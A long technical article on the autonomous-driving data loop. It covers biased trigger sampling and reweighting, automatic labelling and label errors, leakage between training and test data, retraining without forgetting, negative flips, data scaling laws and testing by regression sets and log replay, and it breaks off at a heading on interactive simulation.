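Triggers create bias by design, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one day of a fleet's driving amounts to a million clips. A cyclist appears in 10,000 of them, and the driver brakes hard in 200 of those. The driver also brakes hard in 1,980 of the other 990,000.

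If hard braking is the only trigger, the server receives 2,180 clips, and 9.2% of them show a cyclist. This makes cyclists seem nine times as common as they are. Worse, every driver in these clips who meets a cyclist brakes hard, compared with only 2% on the road. An end-to-end model trained on these clips could learn to brake hard for cyclists who pose no danger.

Engineers can correct the proportions by weighting each clip by one divided by its chance of selection. If one clip in 100 of some kind reached the server, each counts 100 times. But the trigger could not select a calm drive past a cyclist, and weighting can't make up for clips that the server doesn't have. The cars therefore also need to send a random sample. Here they add one in 100 of the clips without hard braking, which is 9,978 clips, 98 of them with a cyclist.

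| | All driving | Trigger only | Trigger and random sample | The same, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 1,000,000 | 2,180 | 12,158 | about 1,000,000 |
| Clips with a cyclist | 10,000 | 200 | 298 | 10,000 |
| Share with a cyclist | 1% | 9.2% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Hard braking when a cyclist appears | 2% | 100% | 67% | 2% |

The random sample needs more than four times as many uploads as the trigger, but it recovers both figures.

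Engineers need these weights mainly to estimate how often something happens on the road, or how often a model will make mistakes there. The training data doesn't have to match the proportions on the road. Extra examples of rare events help a model, and large weights are risky because if a clip counts 100 times, any error in its label does too. For training, it may be enough to include plenty of uneventful clips of cyclists.

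### Automatic labels

The offline model that labels the clips is larger than the model in the car, and it can also use later frames to label earlier ones. In the first frames, the tyre in the lane may be a few dark pixels 100 metres away. Three seconds later it fills much more of the picture, and the offline model recognises it. Because the car recorded its own movement, software can calculate where the tyre lay in every earlier frame and draw a box there. The driving model then trains on the early frames with a correct label that nobody could have given from those frames alone.

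This works best for stationary objects. *VSRD++* (2025), a method for labelling objects in three dimensions from camera images, is unreliable for objects that are moving, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. It therefore gives each label a confidence score based on how well the three-dimensional box matches a box in the image, and labels with low scores count for less in training. A child stepping out from behind a van is both moving and partly hidden, so the labels that matter most for safety can end up with the least influence, which makes clips like this good ones to send to a person.

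The purpose of automatic labels is to train a good model, and they don't have to be perfect for that. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) expresses this as choosing the set of automatically labelled data, S_A, that minimises

E[ℓ(x, y; f(S_A))],

where f(S_A) is the model trained on those data, and ℓ is its error on a new example x whose true label is y. E stands for the average over all such examples.

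Automatic labels work well as training data, though most experiments mix in some human labels. *UniLiPs* (2026) trained a lidar detector for motorways on 20% human and 80% automatic labels, and it came close to one trained entirely on human labels. *MonoSOWA* (2025) trained a vehicle detector on automatic labels, then refined it with a quarter of the human labels, and it beat a detector trained from scratch on all the human labels. Both results concern vehicles or motorway traffic, where examples are plentiful, and may not hold for rarer objects such as tyres.

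Vision-language models can also automatically label data with descriptions and reasons. *SteerVLA* (2026) draws boxes and planned paths onto the images to help the model estimate positions and distances. The model then writes out its reasoning and a detailed driving instruction, without human supervision. *Strategic Fusion of Vision Language Models* (2025) adds the vehicle's recorded motion and a list of detected objects, so that the description doesn't depend on the images alone.

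### How often labels are wrong

Human labels are an imperfect standard to check against. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public image collections, including the street scenes of KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every object they could find in three rounds. Others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then voted on what each box contained. The table gives the errors as a share of the original labels. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose type at least 80% of the voters agreed on.

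| Error in the original labels | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, strict | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object missing | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Box badly placed | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong type | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first KITTI figure overstates the labelling errors, because the recount included areas that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled. The strict columns are a fairer guide to the errors that matter for nearby traffic. Experts who reviewed a sample found that the new labels still missed 11.6% of the visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

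A detector trained on data with missing labels learns to ignore real objects, and testing on such data distorts its score. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels and 27.3 against the corrected ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that accepts written object names, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues found that most rankings did not change after the correction, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first. A carmaker that compared the two on the original labels would have picked the one that was worse at finding everything in the picture.

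Even a small share of objects labelled with the wrong type makes a detector less precise. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) gave a wrong type to a fifth of the labelled objects in a tenth of KITTI. Software then corrected most of these errors, bringing the labels to 95.7% accuracy. A detector trained on the corrected labels still reached a precision of only 42.55, compared with 47.16 on the original labels. The experiment used few human labels, which probably made each error matter more.

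Software can also search for label errors, usually by looking for places where a detector disagrees with the labels. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) found that the best such methods missed up to 66% of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels. In the larger study, ranking the disagreements by the detector's confidence beat three purpose-built methods. On Cityscapes, this ranking found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its proposals were real errors. Reviewing every disagreement would have found nearly all the errors, but a person would have had to look at about 67 cases for each error found.

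*Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) instead uses co-teaching, a training method meant to tolerate label errors. Two networks train side by side, and each selects the labels closest to its own predictions for the other to learn from. Both networks may leave out a rare object because its label differs too much from their predictions.

### Do people and models agree?

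The share of labels on which a person and a model agree can mislead when one answer is very common. If both call 90% of clips "ordinary" at random, they agree 82% of the time by chance. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. An observed agreement of 91% in this example gives a kappa of only 0.5, where 1 is perfect. The comparison also has to be blind. In *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of written explanations for automated driving, two people labelled independently without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

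Language models agree very closely with people when labelling text. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), three language models voted on questions about the written reasoning of driving models, such as which action it stated. On 200 samples, agreement (kappa) between the vote and a human ranged from 0.949 to 1.000. Labelling video is much harder. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), the best model answered 57% of the questions correctly and people answered 62.5% correctly. People did better with moving pictures than with a collage of frames, so a labelling tool should play the clip. Newer models may have closed the gap, but people who get more than a third of the answers wrong are poor judges of a model's labels.

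People usually check a sample of the automatic labels. If they find no errors in 300 randomly chosen labels, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But checking existing labels doesn't reveal objects that were never labelled, so the checkers have to look at whole frames. A random sample also contains few rare cases. Of the 40,400 clips that the example fleet uploads each day, a random 300 would include about three that show a tyre, so engineers should sample rare cases separately.

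Checkers can also be swayed by the label they are shown. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggesting an object type raised the share of votes for it by about 6 percentage points on Cityscapes and by nearly 17 points on kitchen objects from another collection, but they found no such effect on KITTI. The effect seems to grow when the objects are hard to tell apart.

### Why labelling is slow in carmaking

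Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe about labelling data for driving systems. They identified 18 recurring kinds of error, whose causes also explain much of the delay in labelling. They didn't measure that delay in days, and one of the researchers works for a labelling company, but engineers along the whole supply chain described similar problems.

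A carmaker writes labelling requirements for a supplier, which passes them to a labelling firm, and they can arrive incomplete or altered. They can also be very long. One labelling expert argued that annotators "should not have to read 140 pages" to understand their task. Even long guidelines leave gaps, such as whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. Annotators often don't know what the labels are for, so they can't settle such questions sensibly.

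Annotators get answers to their questions slowly or not at all. This lack of feedback was among the most common complaints in the interviews, because annotators repeat a mistake until someone later in the process notices it. The labels may then need rework, and any model trained on them may need retraining. Review could catch mistakes earlier, but one expert said there is too much data for manual review to be economic. Automatic labelling speeds up the drawing of boxes, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* reports that the image model SAM2 cut the manual effort of drawing outlines by 33% to 36%. But automatic labelling doesn't settle what counts as a pedestrian, and some annotators in the interviews had approved whatever the tool produced.

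A weekly meeting between annotators and the engineers who train the model would probably save more time than a faster drawing tool. Companies that label their own data can arrange this most easily.

### Keeping test clips apart

Before training, engineers set some clips aside to test the new model. Choosing frames at random makes the test too easy, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and can end up in both the training and test sets. Babu and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners at a carmaker, one of whom had pooled the images from several vehicles and put a random 70% into training and the rest into validation. Such mistakes were mostly discovered in pilot projects, when a model did suspiciously well in situations for which it had little data.

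Training and test data can overlap even when no clip is split between them, because cars keep returning to the same streets. In NAVSIM, a widely used test of end-to-end driving, 89.6% of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene, according to Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They redrew the split so that training and test areas hardly overlapped, then compared models trained on each version using 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The three models with sensor input scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when they had not seen the places before. A model without sensor input, which can't recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

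DiffusionDrive lost the most, with a gap of 6.9 points where a training drive had passed in the same direction and 0.7 elsewhere. The models trained on the original split also drew roads that no camera could see, which is hard to explain unless they had memorised the places. Earlier researchers had removed Pittsburgh from the training data, found no loss and concluded that memorising places was unlikely to explain such scores, but they tested partly on artificially redrawn scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes, two models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. The model without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory probably accounts for most of the loss.

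Testing a model on streets from its training data is a bigger problem for some fleets than for others. A robotaxi that works the same streets every day can use what its model has memorised about them, at least until roadworks change the layout. A customer's car has to handle roads that appear in no training clip, so a test on familiar streets overstates how well it will do.

A practical rule is to divide the map into areas and permanently assign each area, with every new clip from it, to training or testing. This matters especially when many cars send pictures of the same tyre at the same slip road, because those pictures all have to go into the same set. Test clips should also be recorded after the last training clip, to show whether the model copes with what has changed since. The practitioners also recommended automatic similarity checks on new data. For this, some use CLIP, a model that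 turns pictures into lists of numbers that can be compared.

They also wanted the test set to stay fixed. One verification engineer said constantly re-splitting the data left no valid test data, because a clip that was in training last month can't test the next model fairly. But a fixed set becomes outdated. A carmaker can keep the old set for comparing one model with the next, and add a new one each year from areas that have never supplied a training clip.

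## Retraining without losing earlier abilities

Once the new clips are labelled and the test clips are set aside, engineers can either train a new model on all the data or continue training the model the cars already use.

### A fresh start or an update

Full retraining starts from the same general-purpose network each time and trains it on old and new data together. Because the old cases are included, the model is unlikely to lose the ability to handle them. Engineers can also leave out a clip that the carmaker had to delete, and the new model will contain no trace of it. But full retraining takes at least as much computing as the original training, however few clips are new. If 400 tyre clips join a dataset of a million, nearly all the computing goes to clips that the old model has already learned from.

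An update starts from the old model's weights and can be very quick. Zhu and colleagues needed 178 seconds to update AdaptAV's small detector with ten passes over one batch of images. But the model may get worse at what it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A carmaker can update often and retrain from scratch occasionally, for example when the network's design changes anyway.

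### Why new cases push out old ones

A network uses the same weights for tyres, cyclists and traffic lights. Training calculates a gradient, g_new, which shows how the error on the new cases responds to each weight, and then moves all the weights a small step of size η against it. The error on the old cases changes by approximately

−η · (g_old · g_new),

where g_old is the gradient for the old cases. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning about tyres also improves the rest of the driving. If they point in opposing directions, the old error rises. *DriveFoundry* uses this expansion to explain how training on one task can help another, and forgetting is the same effect with the opposite sign.

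Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradients g_new = (3, 1) on the new cases and g_old = (−1, 2) on the old ones, and a learning rate of η = 0.01. A step on the new cases alone lowers their error by about 0.10 and raises the old error by about 0.01. Over thousands of steps, these small increases can add up because training ignores the old error. Replay trains on old and new cases together, so the step uses the sum of the gradients, (2, 3). This lowers the new error by about 0.09 and the old error by about 0.04.

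Driving models can lose earlier abilities as training continues. *MindDrive* (2025) trained a driving model by trial and error in a simulator and got its best result after two passes. With more passes, the driving score fell from 78.04 to 73.69 and the share of routes completed successfully fell from 55.09% to 45.12%. The paper attributes the decline to forgetting, as the model fitted itself to recent experience and lost some of its understanding of scenes.

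Models built on general vision-language networks start with broad knowledge of objects, which training on driving data can erode. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) measures this loss with 900,000 questions about rare scenes, spread over 180,000 frames. It shows one such model, RecogDrive, overlooking obstacles after its driving training. This forgetting is a particular problem for a data loop, because a carmaker may have chosen the general network for its knowledge of unusual objects.

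Replay is the simplest protection, but it requires the carmaker to keep the old clips. Some methods protect the weights instead. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, adds a penalty to the training error:

(λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_old,i is its value in the old model, and F_i estimates how much the old model's predictions depend on it. The penalty resembles the one in FedProx, but it penalizes changes to important weights more heavily. λ controls the penalty's overall strength.

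Engineers can also freeze the old network and train only small added parts, called adapters. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested both approaches on a driving planner that had to learn its own hard cases. Retraining the whole planning part improved the overall score only marginally and caused severe forgetting. The paper's adapter method cut forgetting by 41% compared with retraining that part by reinforcement learning, and handled the hard cases better. EWC protected general driving well but left 39.6% of the hard cases unsolved, the largest share of any method tested. A penalty strong enough to preserve old abilities can also stop the model from learning from a few rare clips.

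The order of updates also affects which method works best. *ContinualDrive* (2026) simulated a series of updates by grouping scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of driving logs, by type. It compared full updates with adapters, with and without replay, on two planners and in three orders. Changing the order altered the final ranking of the methods far more than changing the random seed did. For one planner with replay, whether the leading method kept its large lead depended on when a single damaging update came in the series. A carmaker can't choose the order in which its fleet finds problems, so a method that did well in one series of updates may do badly in the next.

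### Xiaomi's update rule

The carmaker Xiaomi sets out its version of the loop in *DriveFoundry*, published in November 2026. Round k starts with a dataset D_k, a model with weights Θ_k and a set of failures E_k:

ΔD_k = Annotate(Select(E_k))

D_{k+1} = Merge(D_k, ΔD_k)

Θ_{k+1} = Update(Θ_k; ΔD_k ∪ Replay(D_k))

The first line selects the failures worth fixing and adds or corrects their labels. The second adds the corrections to the dataset, replacing any labels they contradict. The third continues training the existing model on the corrections plus a sample of earlier data. Engineers then evaluate the new model, and its failures become E_{k+1}. The formula does not specify the size of the replayed sample.

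Xiaomi's model proposes several paths and picks one, so it can fail by leaving out a good path or by picking a bad one. Suppose the best possible path past the tyre scores 10 points, the best path the model proposes scores 7, and the path it picks scores 4. Three of the 6 lost points come from not proposing the best path, which engineers can fix by adding a good path round the tyre to the training data. The other three come from picking badly, which calls for better ratings of the proposed paths.

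Engineers can't know before retraining which corrections will improve driving most, so Xiaomi selects failures by their severity, the coverage of similar scenes, disagreement between models and the cost of labelling.

Xiaomi's experiments mostly compare its finished model with other models or with versions that lack some of its parts. The 9-billion-parameter version came too close to other road users in 19.1% of 1,607 simulated scenarios, compared with 21.9% for NVIDIA's 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, although the NVIDIA model made slightly more progress along its routes.

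In the test closest to a data loop, Xiaomi trained each version of its model on 20,000 new samples and tested how well it changed lanes early for roadworks and drove round a stationary vehicle. Half of the samples were similar-looking scenes that call for a different response, such as a roadside barrier that doesn't block the lane. A version that works out the reason for a manoeuvre before planning it passed 84.5% of the roadworks clips and 73.5% of the stationary-vehicle clips, compared with 60.5% and 45.5% for a version without that step.

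Both versions trained on the new samples, so the difference between them comes from the model's design, and the size of the gain from the samples is unknown. None of the experiments compares the model after one round with the model after the next, or with the same model trained without replay. Xiaomi lists retention over repeated training cycles among the open questions. Its road test showed only that the model can run ten times a second on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The update rule is sensible, but the paper doesn't yet show that it prevents forgetting.

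### AdaptAV, a small loop from end to end

Zhu and colleagues measured successive rounds in August 2026, with much smaller models. Their method, AdaptAV, uses a large offline model, Faster R-CNN, as a teacher for SSD-MobileNet, a detector small enough to run in a vehicle. They first trained both models on 35,712 images from Waymo's public dataset and tested them on 3,968 others. They measured performance by average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect detector.

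| Object | Teacher | Vehicle model |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 45% | 17% |
| Car | 72% | 49% |
| Bicycle | 41% | 18% |
| Sign | 48% | 9% |
| Mean | 52% | 23% |

They then simulated a vehicle arriving somewhere new by switching to BDD100K, a dataset neither model had seen. They used 39,973 frames from 200 videos, 90% for training and 10% for validation. The training frames arrived in four batches of about 9,000. For each batch, the teacher labelled the frames and the vehicle model trained on those labels until it stopped improving. The resulting model was the starting point for the next batch.

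The researchers compared three ways of thinning out the frames:

- Periodic sampling keeps one frame in every n.
- Density-based sampling keeps the frame with the most objects in each interval.
- Event-based sampling keeps a frame when an object appears or disappears.

Event-based sampling gave the lowest validation error overall. It can skip frames at a red light when nothing changes and keep several in quick succession on a busy street. But it relies on the teacher to detect objects, so a tyre the teacher misses never counts as an event.

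The vehicle model's average precision for cars on BDD100K rose from 0.6% before retraining to nearly 60% after the four rounds. The researchers also put the system on a small autonomous shuttle, which recorded about 14,000 frames, a little over 15 minutes of video. They kept one frame in five and retrained in four rounds, and the validation error fell.

The rise to nearly 60% is hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues don't say which labels they used for validation. BDD100K comes with its own labels, but if the teacher labelled the validation frames, the 60% measures how well the small model copies the teacher, including its mistakes. The teacher is often wrong, with an average precision of 45% for people on Waymo's images and an unknown figure on BDD100K. For the shuttle, Zhu and colleagues mention only the teacher's labels, so the falling error there probably shows growing agreement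 with the teacher and may not show better detection.

They also don't say whether they split BDD100K by video or by frame. Neighbouring frames are a fifth of a second apart and nearly identical. If the researchers split the frames at random, each validation frame would have a 99% chance of having at least one neighbour in the training set.

The near-zero starting score is also odd, because the same model scored 49% for cars on Waymo's images, and a new camera and new cities would not normally cause such a large drop. A mismatch in how the software prepared the images or numbered the object types could have caused part of it. That would fit the very large improvement after a single pass through the data, because training easily corrects such a mismatch.

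Zhu and colleagues didn't retest the final model on Waymo's images, and they describe no replay, so their system could have forgotten much of its original training without anyone noticing. A convincing repeat would validate on human-labelled frames from videos not used for training, and report scores on both datasets after every round.

AdaptAV shows that the loop can run quickly and with little computing power for a small model. The vehicle could also switch over smoothly by running the old and new detectors side by side, which raised the time per image only from 4.7 to 5.0 milliseconds. But the method can transfer only what the teacher model can detect. Neither model had a category for tyres, so no number of rounds would have taught the vehicle to detect one.

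### Negative flips

A retrained model can also fail cases that the old model handled correctly, even when its average accuracy improves. For example, if accuracy on the same 100,000 test cases rises from 95.0% to 95.5%, the new model might have corrected 1,500 of the old model's errors and made 1,000 new ones.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 93,500 | 1,500 | 95,000 |
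| Old model wrong | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 95,500 | 4,500 | 100,000 |

The new model solves 2,000 cases that the old one got wrong (2.0% of the total) and fails on 1,500 that the old one got right (1.5%). These 1,500 failures are called negative flips. Accuracy improves by only half a percentage point, and negative flips make up a third of the new model's errors.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test cases, here 1.5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 1.6%. Neither rate accounts for severity. If the 2,000 solved cases are slightly untidy lane changes and the 1,500 new failures involve pedestrians, the update has made the car more dangerous.

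Drivers notice negative flips more than improvements in average performance. A driver supervising the car learns which junctions it handles well and may pay less attention there. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) mentions driver supervision as one of the settings where researchers first raised this problem.

Even without forgetting in the usual sense, a retrained model can also produce negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* describes earlier experiments in which two models that differed only in their random starting weights produced many negative flips. Cases near the boundary between two answers can get a different answer in each training run. So although full retraining protects average performance on old data, it can still change many individual results.

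### Ways to reduce flips

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, measured this with a model that sorts requests to a voice assistant by purpose. The old model had learned from 1,000 sentences, and the update added 500. They compared a model trained afresh on all the sentences, the old model trained further on all of them, and a blend of the old weights with the further-trained ones:

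θ_blend = α · θ_old + (1 − α) · θ_new

With α = 0.3, a weight of 0.20 in the old model and 0.60 in the new one becomes 0.48.

| | Accuracy | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 81.8% | – |
| Trained afresh | 83.4% | 3.3% |
| Old model trained further | 83.2% | 2.8% |
| Blend of old and new weights | 83.4% | 1.4% |

The blend was as accurate as full retraining but made less than half as many new errors, about 56 instead of 132 on 4,000 test sentences. Averaging the weights of 16 further-trained models before blending reduced the rate of new errors to 0.7%, but required 16 training runs.

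Blending works only if the new model started from the old one. Training then changes the weights only a little, and the weights in between also give good models. A model trained from scratch ended up three times as far from the old one, and blending the two gave poor results. Engineers can choose α after training by testing several values, whereas a penalty such as EWC's needs a new training run for each setting. Blending helped less when the update added new categories. On a set of news articles that gained a fourth topic, the blend had about as many flips as full retraining.

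A carmaker faces that harder case when it adds a type of object, such as electric scooters, to its detector. The new type competes with the old ones, so the detector may start to label some cyclists as scooters. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, tested a remedy on photographs. During training, they added a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories, so the network had to separate the old categories more clearly to get them right. They removed the bonus after training. Because this alone would make the model weak on the new categories, they also trained it to imitate both the old model, where that was right, and a fresh model trained on all the categories.

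On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, ordinary retraining with added categories produced 9.15% negative flips, and this method reduced them to 6.09%. The overall error rate was nearly unchanged, at 32.8% instead of 32.9%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, flips fell from 14.04% to 9.26%. An older method that only imitates the old model's correct answers produced 8.09% on ImageNet and 11.94% on CIFAR-100.

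These experiments used text and photographs, where each case has one right answer, but a driving model produces a path, and several paths may be acceptable. Engineers would first have to define a correct result for each test scene, such as getting through without a collision or a traffic violation. Blending is still easy to try on a driving model because it needs only the two sets of weights and does not change the computing load in the car.

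None of these methods removes flips entirely, and engineers can't easily predict which cases will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* looked for warning signs in language models and found none that worked everywhere. A carmaker has to run the old and new models on the same cases and examine each case where the new model does worse.

### What more driving data buys

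If forgetting is under control, adding data should improve the model, though each addition should help less. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this at NVIDIA in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, using datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Their model predicts the car's path for the next three seconds from camera images. They kept the training, validation and test drives in separate geographical areas, which avoids the doubt about AdaptAV's validation frames.

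Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error at the end of the three seconds from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. The researchers fitted the results with the curve

error = ε + β · x^c,

where x is the number of hours, c is negative, and ε is the error that would remain with unlimited data. From the curve, they estimated how many more hours each further improvement would take:

| Further reduction in error | Additional hours of driving |
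|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |

A 5% reduction is less than five centimetres. The example fleet of one million cars could easily record the driving, since it drives about a million hours a day at 40 km/h. Compressed video from one camera for 273,000 hours would take up about 980 terabytes, and uploading it would cost roughly $590,000 at American consumer prices. But the fitted curve levels off only 6% to 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, so this model could hardly improve further whatever the fleet recorded. The estimates also tend to be optimistic. A curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

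When Naumann and colleagues increased a driving model from 18.4 to 31.5 million parameters, it needed only about 3,000 hours of recordings to match the smaller model's performance with 8,192. A carmaker whose model has stopped improving should therefore check whether the network is too small before collecting more data, although the car's computer limits how large the network can be.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues studied a much larger Waymo dataset in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). It covers 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers, which is fewer miles than Waymo's driverless fleet now drives in a week. They trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, to predict how the car and other road users will move. The models take detected objects and maps as input instead of camera images.

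The error fell steadily as computing increased. With ten times the computing, the best results come from a model with about 4.3 times as many parameters and a dataset with about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing, which makes them easier to run in a car. The curve showed signs of flattening here too, and Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the main causes are the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simplified input.

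The two studies differ on whether better prediction leads to better driving. In Waymo's simulations, failures fell as more computing was used for training, where a failure meant a collision or much more or less progress than the human driver had made. In NVIDIA's, the distance driven before the car left the road stopped improving at around one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues tested only two motorway scenarios, with simulated camera images that differ from real ones. They also attribute the plateau to imitation learning, because a model trained to copy good drivers gets few examples of a car drifting out of its lane and so doesn't learn how to recover. Paths that lead the car back to the lane centre would supply those examples, which more ordinary driving won't.

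The choice of clips matters as well as the number of hours. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which adding rare scenarios improved a model more than adding random ones. Similarly, in the MOSAIC experiment, 720 chosen clips helped as much as 4,000 random ones. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of NVIDIA's dataset, so most of each additional hour repeated what the model could already do.

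The movements of other road users are an additional source of training data that is easy to collect. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of the vehicles and pedestrians around the car, then tested them on the car itself. Ten miles of observed driving helped as much as two to three miles of the car's own driving. All the observations came from Waymo's vehicles, which have a good view of their surroundings, so observations from a customer's car with fewer sensors would probably be less useful.

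### Generated variations of a failure

When cars in use have revealed a problem but recorded few examples of it, engineers can generate more. Xu and colleagues' survey of end-to-end training describes three sources: simulators, three-dimensional reconstructions of recorded scenes, and world models, which generate video of how a scene could continue. From one clip of a tyre, an engineer could produce versions at night, in rain, at a higher speed or with the tyre half hidden behind a van. The software that places the tyre also records its exact position, so labelling takes almost no extra work.

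Training an end-to-end model also requires knowing what the car should have done. A recording shows with certainty only what followed from the path the driver took. *DriveFoundry* therefore uses recorded outcomes only for that path, and judges alternatives by rules, simulation or human review. It also mentions World Engine, a system that expands rare critical scenes into many variations for training, but argues that generated drives alone don't identify what the model got wrong, so engineers still have to diagnose the original failure.

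If every generated clip contains a tyre, a model may learn to recognise the generator's slightly unnatural road surface instead of the tyre. Engineers can guard against this by using the same generator to make scenes with harmless patches of tar or an empty lane. Generated variations are also limited by the original clips. A hundred variations on each of 400 clips make 40,000 clips, but they still come from only 400 real encounters, and the generator may never produce the odd shape of a shredded tyre.

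Engineers can test whether the generated clips help by training two copies of the old model, one on the real clips with replay and the other on the same data plus the generated clips, and comparing them on real recordings only. If the model trained with generated clips detects more real tyres but also brakes for more real patches of tar, the generator needs improvement before its clips are used in the next round.

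## Testing the retrained model

After retraining, engineers have to decide whether the new model should replace the one already in the cars. They usually start with cheap tests on recordings and finish on public roads. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat* and found no standard sequence of tests. Teams go back to earlier tests whenever the software or the test scenes change.

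### Regression sets

A regression set is a fixed collection of scenes, mostly past failures, that a new model has to handle. After fixing the tyre problem, engineers would add some tyre clips that they kept out of training, along with clips of tar patches that the car should ignore. They then run the old and new models on the same scenes and examine every negative flip, which is a scene that the old model handled correctly and the new one doesn't. Because the scenes are identical, even a small set can reveal a difference that would take months to notice on the road.

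The test set can contain only failures that somebody has already found. Engineers also choose the next training clips based on which test scenes the candidate model fails, so after several rounds the score can rise faster than the driving improves.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, measured a similar effect in a loop that ran without people. An end-to-end model trained on scenes from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A second network, trained inside the same loop, decided whether to keep each new version. It kept three versions, and all three drove worse than their predecessors in Boston, where the model had never trained. More accurate scoring would not have solved the problem. In another set of runs, the loop would have approved 8 of 15 new versions if it had used exact scores on its own test frames, although these versions did worse in Boston.

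A sealed test keeps its scenes and results hidden from the training process. It compares the old and new models one recorded drive at a time and updates a confidence interval for the average difference after each. It accepts the new model once the whole interval lies above zero, rejects it once the interval lies below zero, and keeps the old model if the scenes run out first. Researchers tried the test on 76 pairs of models whose true difference they knew, and it accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 deteriorations. A carmaker could do the same by giving engineers one regression set for daily work and having a separate team keep another hidden.

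### Log replay

In log replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the model and look at what it detects and plans. This is unrelated to the replay of old data in training. Log replay is a good test of perception because whether the model detects the tyre in a given frame doesn't depend on what the car does afterwards.

Log replay is a much weaker test of planning because the recording follows what the original driver did. If the candidate wants to brake, the next frame still shows the car moving at full speed, and the van behind it keeps its distance. Nobody can tell from the recording whether the van would have stopped in time. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses the CARLA simulator because a simulator, unlike a real road, can run the same scene again with a different action. Log replay also hides accumulating errors. A model that drifts ten centimetres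 to the left every second would soon leave its lane, but each new frame puts it back where the human driver was.

The usual score is the average distance between the planned path and the one the driver took. *ContinualDrive* shows that this score can improve while simulated driving gets worse. In 12 runs that updated a planner called PlanTF, the final model had a lower path error than the deployed model in 6, but a lower driving score in simulation in all 12. The table shows one set of runs. Engineers tested the same models in 56 simulated scenes, and the deployed model passed 32.

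| PlanTF | Path error in log replay | Driving score in simulation | Newly failed scenes | Newly passed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 3.56 m | 0.528 | – | – |
| All weights retrained | 5.49 m | 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| Adapters only | 4.84 m | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
| Adapters, with old data mixed in | 3.03 m | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |

The last model follows the recorded drivers more closely than the deployed model does, so it would have passed a test based on path error. But it fails nine scenes that the deployed model handled. The drop in its driving score is small enough that it could be chance in this run alone, which is a reason to look at all 12 runs.

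Log replay can also underrate a model. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model trained by driving in simulation planned collision-free paths in 53.4% of recorded scenes, compared with 76.5% for one trained on recordings. The first model had mainly learned to get the next stretch of its path right, while the score covered the entire path. Better measures help a little. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) weights each error by the model's uncertainty, which gave a 13% higher correlation with driving in CARLA.

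### Interactive simulation

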